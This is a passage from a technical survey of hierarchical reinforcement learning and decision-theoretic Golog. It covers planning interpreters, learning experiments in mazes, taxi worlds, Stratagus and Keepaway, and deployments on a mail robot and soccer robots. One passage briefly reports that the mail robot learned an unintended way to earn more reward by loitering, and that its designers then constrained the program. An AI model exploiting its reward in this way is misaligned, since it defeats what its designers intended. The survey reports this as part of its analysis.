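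Boutilier and colleagues note that some ways of combining value and success probability would violate the dynamic programming principle that each choice in the best policy is the best from that point on. They claim that their rule does not, which is true only if the rule is applied to each choice separately. Suppose a random event has two equally likely outcomes. In one, the program finishes with a reward of 10. In the other, the agent can either earn 1 and finish, or earn 100 and then certainly fail. BestDo selects finishing, which gives a policy worth (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 with success probability 1. The other policy is worth (10 + 100) / 2 = 55 with success probability 0.5. Neither policy is certain to fail, so if the rule were applied to whole policies, the one worth 55 would be preferred.

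### Why the search grows so fast

If every step offers b options and every option has k outcomes, the search tree has (bk)^h branches after h steps. With four directions and two outcomes each, that is 8^h branches, or 4,096 after 4 steps and about 17 million after 8.

A program reduces this number by fixing most of the steps. In the delivery program, the only choice is whom to visit next. With n recipients there are n! visiting orders and 2ⁿ combinations of who is in or out, so the tree has n! × 2ⁿ branches. This is 8 for two recipients, 3,840 for five, and 3.7 billion for ten. The program makes the search practical for small numbers of recipients, but the growth is still exponential. On the real robot, the search took about 1 second for three recipients and 6 minutes for five.

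Much of this work is repeated. In the example, the value of what remains after a few deliveries depends only on which recipients the robot has already tried. Ten recipients give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets, and a dynamic programming algorithm would solve the problem once for each. BestDo solves it once for each history, because "Ray, then Craig" and "Craig, then Ray" are different situations. But a search through histories considers only states the agent can reach from its current one, and it doesn't need a list of all states. Boutilier and colleagues write that their language does not depend on this form of search, and that they were adding dynamic programming, abstraction and sampling.

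### Planning while executing

The original interpreter plans the whole program before the robot takes its first action. Soutchanski points out two problems with this in *An On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog Interpreter*. If the two parts of a program δ₁ ; δ₂ are independent, the interpreter wastes time by planning them together. If the program senses a value that could be any number, such as the battery voltage, the interpreter can't plan past that point because it has no finite set of outcomes to search.

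His interpreter, published in 2001, alternates between planning and acting. Its planning step, IncrBestDo, returns the best policy and the program that remains after the policy's first action. The robot executes that action and, if it is stochastic, uses its sensors to find out which outcome occurred. The interpreter then plans again with the remaining program in the new situation. Planning happens in the robot's internal model, but once the robot has executed an action, the interpreter never backtracks over it.

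The programmer can also limit the search. In the program optimize(δ₁) ; δ₂, the interpreter ignores δ₂ until δ₁ is finished. If each part has a search tree with 4,096 branches, planning them together means searching about 17 million branches, while planning them separately means searching 8,192. But planning separately can lead to a worse plan if the parts aren't independent. In the earlier example with two doors, optimize(leave the room) ; walk to the goal would send the robot through the near door, for a total cost of 12 instead of 7. Using optimize can therefore lose hierarchical optimality in the same way as using a MAXQ subtask without pseudo-rewards.

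Sensor readings become part of the history. In one of Soutchanski's examples, a robot sets off from (0, 0) toward (2, 3), stops, and then senses that it is at (4, 4), perhaps because somebody carried it there. The axioms for movement rule out that location, but the successor-state axiom for location gives precedence to the reading, so the robot updates its belief and the theory remains consistent.

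Ferrein, Fritz and Lakemeyer, in *On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog for Unpredictable Domains*, found this approach too slow for robots that have to react quickly. The interpreter replans large parts of the program after every action, using the same horizon each time. With an endless program and a horizon of 4, the robot needs a full four-step search before every action instead of one search for every four actions. The advantage is that the robot always looks four steps ahead, while a robot that executes a whole policy before replanning chooses the last action without considering what comes after it.

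Their more basic objection is that Soutchanski's interpreter can't plan past a sensing action. They distinguish active sensing, such as a taxi driver asking a customer for the destination, from passive sensing, such as keeping track of the taxi's position. Active sensing is rare and belongs in the program, but passive sensing happens many times a second. A program that listed every reading would consist mostly of sensing actions, so the interpreter could hardly plan at all.

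### Bounded planning in Readylog

Ferrein and colleagues' own language, Readylog, leaves passive sensing out of the program. During planning, the interpreter uses a simple model of how things will change, such as the robot's expected path. During execution, sensor updates arrive in the background and replace the model's predictions.

The statement solve(h, f, δ) makes the interpreter plan h actions ahead in the program δ, using the reward function f. The robot then executes the whole policy. The designers typically had their soccer robots plan fewer than six actions ahead, since they considered longer plans pointless in a fast-changing environment.

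The interpreter must therefore detect when a policy is out of date. Suppose the program is "if the ball is reachable, intercept it, otherwise do something else". If the ball is reachable at planning time, the policy contains the intercept action but not the condition. If an opponent then blocks the way, a robot following the policy would still go for the ball. To prevent this, Readylog's version of BestDo inserts a marker into the policy that records the condition and its truth value at planning time. When the robot reaches the marker, the interpreter evaluates the condition again. If the result has changed, or if the next action has become impossible, the interpreter abandons the policy and the program can plan again.

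The markers cover the conditions in the program, but not the comparisons of value that led to each choice. If passing the ball was better than shooting at planning time but is now worse, the robot still passes if both actions remain possible and no condition has changed. Planning over a short horizon limits how long such mistakes last.

A short horizon can also lead to a worse choice. In the delivery example with p = 0.6 and horizon 4, visiting Ray first is worth 20 × 0.6 + 4.5 = 16.5, compared with 13.5 for Craig. With horizon 2, the search ends after the first delivery and compares 12 for Ray with 13.5 for Craig, so the robot goes to Craig first and loses 3 on average. The robot makes the same mistake for every p between 0.45 and 0.675.

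Another way to shorten the search is to solve subtasks in advance. In 2003, Ferrein, Fritz and Lakemeyer added options to DTGolog. The interpreter computes the best policy for a subtask, such as leaving a room, and then treats that policy as a single action in larger searches. Suppose crossing a room takes three moves with 8 branches each, or 512 branches in all, while an option for crossing it has two possible exits and two outcomes each, or 4 branches. For two rooms in a row, the tree shrinks from about 262,000 branches to 16. However, the method requires a list of every state in the subtask, which is impractical in a domain like soccer.

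Ferrein and Lakemeyer later replaced this with a library of plans. Before the robot starts, the interpreter expands the search tree for a subtask but leaves the rewards and probabilities as symbols, so it can't choose between branches yet. When the robot needs the subtask, the interpreter fills in the current values, selects the best branches, and stores the resulting policy with the current state. If the same state comes up again, the interpreter looks up the policy. In simulated soccer, this cut the average planning time from 0.1 seconds to 0.01 seconds, the smallest time the system could measure. For states to recur, the designers had to divide the field into cells and represent each cell by its center, so the stored policy ignores differences within a cell.

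### Planning from a model and learning from samples

A DTGolog designer has to supply the transition probabilities and rewards, which an ALisp designer can leave for the agent to discover. The quality of the result depends on how accurate these numbers are. If the model puts the probability that Ray is in at 0.8 and the true value is 0.3, the robot will go to him first and lose 3 on average every day. The interpreter doesn't compare its predictions with what happens, so the error persists.

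A learner would discover the error, but only after many deliveries. If p is 0.5, going to Ray first has an expected reward of 14.5, and going to Craig first has 13.5. The outcomes vary so much that the robot would have to try each order about 490 times before the difference in average reward was twice its standard error. DTGolog finds the better order before the robot makes any deliveries, so the robot doesn't have to try bad options to rule them out.

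ALisp and DTGolog also represent states differently. DTGolog's counterpart of a joint state is a pair consisting of the remaining program and the current situation, and the interpreter generates these pairs only as the search reaches them. The axioms and the program refer to people in general, so the delivery program works unchanged for any set of recipients. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, distinguish two main uses of first-order languages in MDP planning and reinforcement learning: to specify an MDP compactly, and to represent policies that carry over from one instance to another. DTGolog uses its first-order language to specify the MDP. The policy it computes applies only to one starting situation, so if a third recipient appears, the interpreter has to search again. A table learned in ALisp can be used from any joint state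 that the agent has visited often enough, but a new recipient would usually require new entries.

### Learning the choices in a Golog program

An agent can also learn to fill Golog's choice points by trial and error. Finzi and Lukasiewicz showed how to apply reinforcement learning to the first-order MDP that a Golog program induces. Beck and Lakemeyer, in *Reinforcement Learning for Golog Programs*, extended this to a first-order SMDP, so that the agent updates its Q-values only at the program's nondeterministic choice points, as in HAMQ-learning.

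Unlike a finite-state machine, a Golog agent that runs continuously is never in the same situation twice, because a situation is a history and histories only get longer. A table with one entry per situation would never get a second sample for any entry, so the learner has to group situations by what is true in them. In the delivery example, the history in which Ray got his mail and the one in which he was out both satisfy the formula "the robot has tried Ray, has not tried Craig, and is due at minute 30". The value of the remaining delivery is 4.5 in both, so they can share an entry. The follow-up paper by Beck and Lakemeyer (2011), *Reinforcement Learning for Golog Programs with First-Order State-Abstraction*, uses abstraction to keep the number of states from exploding.

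This combination is useful to a designer who knows the rules of an environment but not its probabilities. The precondition and successor-state axioms describe what each action can do, and the agent learns the probability and value of each outcome.

### Guarantees instead of averages

*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) describes a method that produces a policy for executing a Golog program, filling in its choices so that the execution achieves a given goal whatever the environment does. The goal is written in LTLf, a logic for statements about finite sequences of events, with terms such as "eventually" and "always until".

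The method builds a finite game that covers all possible executions of the program and tracks how much of the goal each has fulfilled. The agent moves by choosing options at the choice points, and the environment moves by choosing outcomes. A position is winning if the program can end there with the goal fulfilled, or if the agent has an option for which every outcome leads to a winning position. BestDo works through the outcomes in a similar way but takes their weighted average, whereas this method rules out an option if any of its outcomes leads to a position that isn't winning.

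In the delivery example, no policy can guarantee that both people get their mail, because either may be out. BestDo would still return the order with the highest expected reward. A policy can guarantee the goal "after a failed delivery, return the item to the mailroom before attempting the next delivery", provided that the program includes returning as an option. The policy then has to react to what happened at each office. A goal can also restrict the whole execution, for example by forbidding the robot ever to enter a certain room, and no reward can outweigh it.

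Some requirements involve time, such as a limit of ten minutes between picking up an item and delivering it. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), a thesis, handles these by combining Golog with metric temporal logic, which adds time bounds to "eventually" and "always". It also notes that the computation needed for synthesis from LTLf goals can, in the worst case, grow doubly exponentially with the length of the goal, although the available tools usually perform much better than those for the corresponding logic of infinite sequences.

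## Learning experiments in simulated worlds

By the convergence theorem for HAMQ-learning, the agent will eventually find the best completion of its program. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly it does so and how much faster it learns than an agent without a program. Researchers have run most of these experiments in small simulated worlds that they built themselves or borrowed from earlier papers.

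### The maze and the mail robot

Parr and Russell tested their three-level hallway program in the maze of about 3,600 states. In the planning test, they gave the computer the transition probabilities and used policy iteration, a standard algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In the learning test, the agent learned from experience, and they averaged the results of 10 runs.

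| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | 4,544 seconds | 1,051 seconds (866 to build the reduced problem, 185 to solve it) |
| Q-learning | 9,000,000 iterations | 270,000 iterations |

The program made planning about 4 times as fast, or 25 times as fast excluding the time needed to build the reduced problem. Parr and Russell say their code for building it was far from optimized. Policy iteration found the optimal policy for the maze without the program, and what they call a good policy with it.

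HAMQ-learning does not need to build the reduced problem. As the second row of the table shows, flat Q-learning took about 33 times as many iterations to reach the level that HAMQ-learning reached after 270,000. Even after 20,000,000 iterations, flat Q-learning did not do as well as HAMQ-learning. The best flat policy is at least as good as the best completion, so flat Q-learning must still have been far from converging.

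Andre and Russell compared flat Q-learning with both of their Deliver-Patrol programs, the one that leaves the route open and the one that leaves only the speed open, and averaged the results over 25 runs. They measured the quality of each policy by running it for ten trials of 5,000 steps each.

Andre and Russell report that Q-learning with a suitable program is far faster than flat Q-learning, but they give no ratio. Their learning curves cover about two million steps, fewer than seven for each of the 307,200 entries in the flat learner's table, so the flat learner had little chance to do well in that time.

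### Taxi worlds

In their 2002 paper, Andre and Russell moved to ALisp and used two variants of Dietterich's taxi problem. They report that combining state abstraction with hierarchical optimality led to faster learning of better policies. Skills learned in one problem also carried over to another.

In 2006, Marthi and colleagues compared three learners using the same taxi program, so any difference in results came from the algorithm. The world was a six-by-six grid with two passengers and 15,552 states, and the learning curves are averages of 10 runs. HORDQ learned the exit values directly, while HOCQ computed them from the caller's values and the exit distributions. RORDQ ignored exit values and was therefore only recursively optimal.

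HOCQ learned slightly faster than HORDQ, which surprised Marthi and colleagues because neither learner used any state abstraction for the exit values or exit distributions. RORDQ settled on a slightly worse policy than the other two. It was too willing to accept generous passengers going to remote places.

The loss was small on this small grid. No two squares are more than ten moves apart, so a bad final position adds only a few steps to the taxi's route. The same mistake would add more steps in a larger city.

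Marthi and colleagues then added traffic, which had ten possible levels and changed after each dropoff. They picked the tolls and transition probabilities at random at the start of the experiment. A HOCQ learner without the factored exit condition still learned to drive well, but had trouble reliably learning which passenger to choose. With the condition, it learned as fast as in the world without traffic. In another variant, the traffic drifted slowly upward at every time step and the toll grew with the square of the traffic. A learner that used separators learned much faster than one that had to learn how each choice of passenger would affect the traffic.

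These results suggest that much of the difficulty in learning exit values comes from variables the agent could safely ignore, although the designer told the learner which ones to ignore. None of the curves is for a flat learner, so they show the value of abstraction for an agent that already has a program, not the value of the program itself.

In 2017, Bai and Russell compared HAMQ-INT, their algorithm that skips over internal transitions, with HAMQ-learning and two versions of MAXQ. They used Dietterich's original taxi problem and averaged 400 runs. MAXQ-Q had a pseudo-reward of 1 for finishing the Navigate subtask, and MAXQ-0 had none. MAXQ-Q did better than MAXQ-0, HAMQ-learning did better than MAXQ-Q early in training, and HAMQ-INT did significantly better than HAMQ-learning.

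HAMQ-INT and HAMQ-learning used the same program, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing HAMQ-learning with MAXQ. The MAXQ learners also had to discover that driving comes before picking up. Bai and Russell cite this as an advantage of HAMs, but it means that some of the gap between HAMQ-learning and MAXQ comes from differences in what the designers specified.

Even the cleaner comparison uses a program that favors HAMQ-INT. After the agent selects a direction, the program makes it choose whether to move one square or two. Bai and Russell added this choice partly to create more internal transitions, which HAMQ-INT exploits. HAMQ-INT's advantage would probably have been smaller without it.

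### An ogre in a strategy game

Marthi, Russell and Latham tested concurrent ALisp in Stratagus, an open-source strategy game. They describe the experiment in *Reasoning, Representation, and Learning in Computer Games* (2005), a volume of workshop papers edited by Aha, Muñoz-Avila and van Lent. The agent starts with one peasant and has to collect gold, build a barracks and train footmen to defeat an ogre. Each footman is much weaker than the ogre, but footmen do more damage when they attack as a group. The only measure of success is how long it takes to defeat the ogre.

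The program starts five threads that assign peasants to tasks, train peasants, divide the gold, train footmen and decide when to attack. The agent must learn whether a free peasant should collect gold or build the barracks, whether the next unit should be a peasant or a footman, whether to attack now or wait, and which way each peasant should walk.

A table of Q-values would have been far too large, so the agent estimated each one as a weighted sum of features and learned the weights. One feature was the amount of gold. Another was a peasant's remaining distance to its destination after a move, with the same weight for every peasant. A third was 1 if the agent chose to attack with at least three footmen ready, and 0 otherwise.

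Before learning, the agent trained no extra peasants, so gold came in slowly, and it sent each footman to attack as soon as he was ready. After about 15,000 steps, it trained several peasants, attacked in groups, and defeated the ogre in about half the time. A step lasts roughly a quarter of a second of game time, so the learning took about an hour of play.

The agent had some help in discovering group attacks, because one feature already represented attacking with three or more footmen and learning only had to find its weight. Marthi, Russell and Latham acknowledge that results can depend strongly on the choice of features, and that designing features takes much more time than writing the partial program. They say the task would be difficult for conventional reinforcement learning, but they did not run a conventional learner on it and compared the trained agent only with the untrained one.

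They also expect the full game to need more experience, since the number of samples needed usually grows at least polynomially with episode length. The main paper on the language, published by Marthi and colleagues the same year, also presents results in a complex computer game.

### Keeping the ball from two opponents

Keepaway is the hardest simulated task in this group. The keepers play against two takers, who follow a fixed policy. Positions and speeds are continuous, and the players act every 100 milliseconds, with random errors in their actions. Each episode ends when a taker kicks the ball or the ball leaves the field, and the keepers' reward is the number of time steps the episode lasts.

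Bai and colleagues gave the keepers ready-made skills for staying put, moving in a direction, intercepting the ball, passing and holding the ball. The HAM restricts when each skill is available. A keeper with the ball can pass or hold, the keeper who can reach the ball fastest intercepts it, and the other keepers can stay or move. The agent learns which permitted skill to use, and in which direction and at what speed.

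All of the learners described the state with the same 15 distances and angles and used the same method for estimating values. The baselines were:

- a random player, which picked among the available skills without learning;
- Option, a method by Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann in which each keeper learns separately;
- concurrent-Option, a version in which the keepers share what they learn and select their actions jointly.

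Both Option learners also had a hand-written skill, GetOpen, which moves a keeper without the ball into free space. The HAM learners did not have it and had to learn how to get open.

Concurrent-Option did significantly better than Option. HAMQ-learning overtook concurrent-Option only after about 15 simulated hours of training, or about 540,000 time steps, and HAMQ-INT did best of all. One would expect this pattern if GetOpen is a good skill but not the best one, because a fixed skill saves the learner time at first but the learner cannot improve on it later.

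The Keepaway results have less statistical support than the taxi results. Bai and colleagues averaged each curve over a moving window of 1,000 episodes and mention no repeated training runs, so the curves don't show how much the outcome would vary if they trained the same team again.

### How strong were the competitors?

Flat Q-learning is a weak baseline in the maze, as Parr and Russell partly acknowledge in a footnote saying that eligibility traces would improve its results. Eligibility traces let an agent use each new piece of information to correct its estimates for many earlier steps, while plain Q-learning corrects only the latest one. Parr and Russell add that HAMQ-learning could use traces too. It would probably gain less, though, because it makes fewer decisions between the start and the goal.

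Their step size also put the flat learner at a disadvantage. They used an inverse decay, which in its simplest form sets the step size to 1/n on the nth visit. Suppose an agent always walks straight down a corridor of ten squares to a goal at the far end, and all estimates start at zero. With the 1/n rule, the first square's estimate takes about 9,000 trips to reach half its final value, because each square's estimate averages in all the old, low estimates of the next square. With a constant step size of 1/8, it takes fewer than 80 trips. A program that treats the whole corridor as one choice gets the right value on the first trip with the 1/n rule. In their maze, the agent wanders and moves can slip, so the numbers would differ, but the rule still slows learning over long chains of decisions.

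Prioritized sweeping, which Moore and Atkeson published in 1993, was a better competitor available at the time. It learns a model of the environment and uses it to update its estimates. The maze has about 14,400 state-action pairs. Trying each one 20 times would give a rough model of where each move leads, and would take 288,000 steps plus those needed to reach out-of-the-way squares. This is close to the 270,000 iterations that HAMQ-learning needed. A learner with a program could also build a model, and might then be faster still. The factor of 33 compares two simple learners, and there is no reason to expect the same factor with better ones.

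The later experiments have similar gaps. Bai and colleagues describe a 2009 method by Kalyanakrishnan and Stone that learns both GetOpen and the choice of skills, improving one while keeping the other fixed. This method is the closest competitor to the HAM learners because it also has to learn how to get open, but Bai and colleagues do not use it as a baseline. They also compare only learners with a linear value estimate, although their introduction mentions the successes of deep reinforcement learning.

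A fairer test of partial programs would give the competitor the same knowledge in another form, such as advice it can overrule. In the workshop volume that contains the Stratagus experiment, Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues describe a Keepaway learner that treats a person's rules as soft constraints on its Q-values. They conclude that the method shows promise for reducing the experience a learner needs. Such a learner keeps the full policy space, so bad advice slows its learning but does not rule out the best policy. None of the HAM or ALisp experiments described here includes such a competitor.

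### Effort and familiarity

Learning curves leave out the time the designer spends writing the program. In the maze, the program saved 3,493 seconds of planning, or just under an hour. If writing its 37 machines took more than an hour, policy iteration without the program would have been a faster way to solve this one maze. Computers are much faster now than in 1997, so the program would save even less time today in a world of this size.

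The case for partial programs rests on situations where the designer can reuse the program or the flat problem is too large to solve, but there is less evidence from these situations. One example of reuse is the transfer of skills between two taxi variants. The flat problem in Stratagus is very large, but the experiments there include no flat learner for comparison. Marthi, Russell and Latham also expect the program, the features and the other human input to grow with the domain, and suggest learning some of them instead.

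The experimenters also knew their worlds well. Parr and Russell could include a back-off strategy that gets around any obstacle in their maze because they had drawn the obstacles. Bai and Russell knew that a taxi has to drive before it picks anyone up. Even so, Andre and Russell found that the best behavior in a world they had designed differed from the one their program assumed. Designers will make more of these mistakes in unfamiliar worlds, and the simulations do not show how much worse the resulting programs would be. An experiment could measure this by having several people write programs from a description of a world and reporting the whole range of results.

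Parr and Russell write that their speed-up reflects the knowledge in the HAM, which seems right. The curves therefore show that a learner can use correct knowledge in this form to learn much faster, but not whether people can supply that knowledge without much effort for worlds that matter.

### Building the machines automatically

One objection is that the agent should learn the structure too. Writing programs takes time and expertise, and learned parts have replaced many hand-made ones in machine learning. The objection is stronger when the designer knows little about the world, because the agent's experience is then the better source of information.

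Panov and Skrynnik (2018) tried to build HAMs automatically in *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning*. In their simulated world, a crane has to stack metal cubes into a tower, using a magnet to pick them up. The crane can move in four directions and switch the magnet on or off. Completing the tower earns a reward of 100, and every other action has a tiny penalty.

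They first divide the states into clusters according to how high the magnet is and whether it is holding a cube. Each cluster gets its own machine, in three stages:

1. The algorithm generates small machines by listing the ways to connect a limited number of states. It discards those that break simple rules. For example, an action state must have exactly one successor, and every state must lead to the stop state.
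2. It tests each remaining machine in its cluster, while a standard machine that allows every action controls the crane everywhere else. It keeps the machine if learning converges after a small number of iterations.
3. A second Q-learning process then searches for better machines. Its states are the machines themselves, its actions add or change their parts, and its reward is the total reward that the crane earns with the resulting machine.

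Panov and Skrynnik trained this system on towers of three and four cubes and tested it on a tower of five. The machines it found build the tower on the left and move to the right of the cubes. The crane learned significantly faster with them than with standard Q-learning.

The researchers call these experiments preliminary and say that they did not fully demonstrate the approach. To combine the machines for different clusters, they used a simpler procedure that considers one machine at a time and keeps it if the result improves. People still chose the clusters, the maximum size of a machine and the rules for connecting its states. Standard Q-learning was again the only baseline, and it is unclear whether the learning curves include the experience used in the search. If not, the comparison leaves out the work of finding the machines, just as it would leave out a designer's work if the machines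 were written by hand.

### Hierarchies in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, even a handwritten hierarchy does not always help. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) compares hierarchical and flat reward machines, which are finite-state machines that describe a task by the events that lead to a reward. The machines in a hierarchy can call one another, as HAMs do, but they specify the goal and do not restrict the agent's actions. In tests with handwritten machines in a simulated crafting world, the advantage of the hierarchy was less evident in two scenarios, and in one case the hierarchical learner converged later than the flat one.

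The delay arises because a deep Q-network learns from a store of past experiences and starts training only when the store holds enough of them. The flat learner has one network and one store, while the hierarchical learner has one of each for every machine and has to fill every store. A learner that uses a table has no such delay. The savings from the 1997 and 2000 experiments may therefore shrink when a designer moves the same program to neural networks, especially if the program has many subroutines that the agent rarely uses.

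Since 2023, much of the work on writing structure has shifted to large language models. They make the objection about human effort weaker, because a model can draft a program in seconds. They also make the word "hand-written" less clear. The approaches differ in which part the model writes and which part the agent learns:

- In *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents* (2023), the model only biases the agent's choice among high-level actions during training. The finished policy no longer needs the model. A version with a table also learned block manipulation on a real robot arm much faster and with less experience.
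- In *MaestroMotif* (2024), the model writes the code that chooses among skills, and reinforcement learning produces the skills. The paper names concurrent ALisp among its closest relatives.
- In *CAMEL* (2025), the model writes complete controllers for simulated bodies, which then support the reinforcement learner.
- In *HuGo* (2026), the model writes code that tells a humanoid robot's low-level policy where to stand, where to reach and when to go on to the next stage. It then revises the code after seeing how well the robot did.

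In *MaestroMotif* and *HuGo*, code makes the high-level decisions and learning supplies the low-level movements. The Keepaway program instead uses hand-written movements and learns the high-level decisions. Because the two arrangements divide the behavior between program and learner differently, a result about one may not apply to the other.

Combining a language model's suggestions with learning can reduce the experience an agent needs. According to *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), earlier researchers improved sample efficiency on MineDojo, a benchmark based on Minecraft, by having a slow language model plan and a fast learner carry out the plan. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains that if the language model writes a reward function as code, the agent doesn't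 have to query the model during training.

Programs written by a language model also need human work. *CAMEL* describes its generated controllers as unable to adapt to feedback and potentially unstable. The model writes several candidates, each runs for one episode, and human experts watch videos to pick the best, because the total reward of a single episode can be misleading. For example, a controller that falls forward may be closer to good walking than one that gets more reward by standing still.

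To settle the objection, researchers would have to give hand-written, learned and model-written programs to the same deep reinforcement learner on the same tasks, and count the human hours and computing time for each. No study appears to have done this yet. The separate results suggest that structure from any source can help if it fits the task, but they provide little evidence about which source is best.

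### The case for structure people wrote

Besides speeding up learning, a hand-written program sets bounds on the agent's behavior before training starts. Panov and Skrynnik chose HAMs for a related reason. They consider it especially important in robotics that a controller carries out specific behaviors.

Machines found by automatic search can also be easy to read. A reader can follow the arrows in a small machine and see that the crane will stack cubes on the left. But this is possible only after the search has finished, and another search in a slightly different world may produce a different machine. Code from a language model provides the same assurance as hand-written code if a person checks it and then keeps it fixed during training. If the model keeps revising the code, as in *HuGo*, someone has to check it after every revision.

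This reply is reasonable, but the experiments offer little evidence for it. They measured rewards, the time to finish a task or the length of an episode, and none tested whether people could predict what a trained agent would do. The closest evidence comes from Deliver-Patrol. When the mail robot found an unplanned way to earn more by loitering, Andre and Russell tightened the program, and the robot then learned a worse policy in which the navigation routine did what its name suggests. They propose debugging programs this way, by examining the learned behavior and adjusting the program. The designer gives up some reward for behavior that is easier to anticipate, but in this case had to watch the trained robot to find out what the original program allowed.

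## Trials on robots and in large planning problems

Golog programs ran on physical robots before DTGolog existed. Ferrein and Lakemeyer call the museum guide in Bonn the first realistic large-scale application of Golog. Over several days, a B21 robot made by RWI explained the museum's exhibits to visitors. Plain Golog scheduled the exhibits and managed the robot's interaction with people.

### The mail robot

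Boutilier and colleagues used the same type of robot to carry mail and coffee in their office building. The robot had a laser range finder. An existing software package, BeeSoft, built the map, tracked the robot's position, avoided collisions and planned paths, so DTGolog only had to schedule the deliveries.

Someone in the main office loads the mail, and the robot drives to a recipient's office. The recipient presses a button on the robot to confirm the delivery. If nobody presses it within a certain time, the robot records a failed attempt and goes on to the next person. Each successful delivery earns a reward that starts at a value such as 30 and falls steadily to zero at that person's deadline. Changing the starting value or the rate of decrease changes a person's priority.

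The program leaves open only the choice of whom to serve next. Picking up the items, driving to the office, handing them over and returning to the mailroom are fixed code, because that sequence is obvious to a programmer while the best order of recipients is not. A guard condition allows one attempt per person. When Ray became less likely to be in, the interpreter put Craig first without any change to the program.

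| Recipients | Planning time | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 second | 0.94 |
| 4 | about 9 seconds | 0.93 |
| 5 | about 6 minutes | 0.88 |

For comparison, they also ran the interpreter with a program that allows any feasible action at any time. The interpreter could search completely only to a horizon of seven actions, which took about 1 minute and was barely enough to serve one person. The plan for five people is about 30 actions long. Even if each further action only tripled the search time, an unconstrained search to that horizon would take about 180,000 years.

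With five people and seven locations, the MDP has more than 2.7 billion states. Boutilier and colleagues concluded that dynamic programming could not solve it without the program or some other structure to exploit. Storing one eight-byte number per state would take about 22 gigabytes, which was too much for an office computer in 2000 but fits in a workstation's memory today. But their count leaves out time, which the rewards depend on.

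The program's own search also grows quickly. Adding a fourth recipient multiplied the planning time by about 9, and adding a fifth multiplied it by about 40. A sixth would multiply the number of visiting orders and outcomes by at least 12, so planning would take more than an hour. Six minutes was tolerable for this robot because requests arrived only once a day. Planning seems unlikely to stay tractable with the same exhaustive search and an open choice among dozens of people, although Boutilier and colleagues expected programs of this type to keep it tractable for a robot that serves that many people and has to recharge its batteries.

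The success probabilities in the table are the model's predictions and correspond to a failure risk of about 2 percent per recipient. Boutilier and colleagues don't report how many rounds the robot completed, how often it got stuck or how often the people it visited were in, so readers can't compare the predicted 0.88 with the robot's actual success rate.

The program also excludes some good plans. The robot serves one person at a time, so it never delivers to two neighbors on one trip. If their offices are five minutes from the mailroom, the robot makes two ten-minute round trips instead of one. The guard prevents a second attempt later in the day, even if Ray is likely to be back by then. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge the first restriction, but point out that it does no harm if the robot can carry only one item, and that otherwise the faster planning may be worth the loss in plan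 quality. They did not measure this loss, although a two-person problem might have been small enough to compare with a program that allows combined trips.

Soutchanski tested his on-line interpreter, which alternates between planning and acting, on a B21 robot in a real office. The robot's low-level software came from the museum guide. He reports that the tests were successful and that cutting off the search at points chosen by the programmer let the robot compute parts of its policy in real time. He does not give planning times or the number of runs. The tests also raised the new problem of how to compute the next part of a policy while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

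### Robot soccer

Soccer robots have much less time to plan. Ferrein's team at Aachen used Readylog, its real-time dialect of Golog, in the middle-size league of RoboCup, the robot soccer championship (Ferrein 2007, *Robot Controllers for Highly Dynamic Environments With Real-time Constraints*). The robots were 80 centimeters tall, weighed 70 kilograms and could move at up to 3 meters per second. Each had two computers with 933-megahertz Pentium III processors.

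The part of the program for the attacker closest to the ball works as follows:

1. If the robot can score directly, it shoots without planning.
2. Otherwise, if it doesn't have the ball, it sets off to intercept it.
3. While it is on its way, the interpreter plans up to four actions ahead. The first action in the plan is to continue whatever the robot is doing, so planning and driving overlap. This is a simple answer to the problem Soutchanski encountered.
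4. The plan then tests whether the robot has the ball and chooses among a shot, a dribble followed by a shot, a dribble to one of several tactical points, and a turn to one of four angles that frees a blocked ball.
5. After the turn, either the robot itself or a teammate goes for the ball and tries to score.

In the cooperative version of the last step, the robot plans an action that only its teammate can carry out. During execution, the interpreter treats that action as an immediate success and moves on, so the pass works only if the teammate's own program sends it to the ball. A shared world model helps by showing every robot which of them is best placed to intercept.

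The designers had to keep the action models crude. Interception succeeds with probability 0.2 in the model, a figure based on watching the robots. If it fails, the model assumes that nothing has changed, although in a real game the ball and the opponents will have moved. Ferrein argues that no guess about the failure case would be much better, and that more detailed models would make planning too slow. His team logged the planning times at the 2004 championship:

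| Situation | Plans | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot without the ball | 698 | under 0.01 s | 0.094 s | 0.45 s |
| Robot with the ball | 117 | 0.17 s | 0.536 s | 2.11 s |

Planning took longest when the robot had the ball, because it then had more options. Ferrein considers half a second of planning borderline for a soccer robot. In 2.1 seconds, an opponent as fast as his own robots could cover about six meters. Modern processors would shorten these times, but if each additional action multiplies the work by eight, a computer 100 times as fast can plan only about two actions further ahead.

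These logs show that decision-theoretic planning ran on a moving robot in competition, usually within the time available, but not that it won games. A fair test would have been to play matches with the planner replaced by a fixed order of preference among the same actions, and Ferrein doesn't report one for the real robots. The closest comparison is from a computer game, Unreal Tournament 2004. Ferrein and Lakemeyer report that their Readylog players were competitive with the game's built-in players, especially at capturing the opponents' flag, even though the built-in players had access to the whole state of the game and the Readylog players only to what they could see. The two kinds of player also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of planning either.

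### Fixed rules for a robot that is lost

The soccer program also contains rules that no plan can override. The main loop gives top priority to checking the robot's confidence in its position, and if this falls below a threshold, a special routine takes over. Ferrein considered letting the robot drive around until it recognized its surroundings, but rejected this because it could disturb the game or score an own goal. Estimating the position from the teammates' view of the ball usually succeeded, but he judged it best for the robot to stop and wait for a person, since a stationary robot can't damage the field or other robots.

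The next rule makes the robot leave the penalty area after 7 or 8 seconds, whatever it was planning to do, because the league allowed a robot to stay there for only 10 seconds. Ordinary play, including all the planning, has the lowest priority.

A designer can write such rules in a few lines, and they apply whatever the reward function is. But they depend on the robot's estimate of its situation. A robot that is confident about a wrong position doesn't trigger the first rule and may drive at full speed toward the wrong goal. How much protection the rule provides depends on how often robots lost their position without detecting it. Ferrein's account of the main program doesn't report this rate or the number of collisions.

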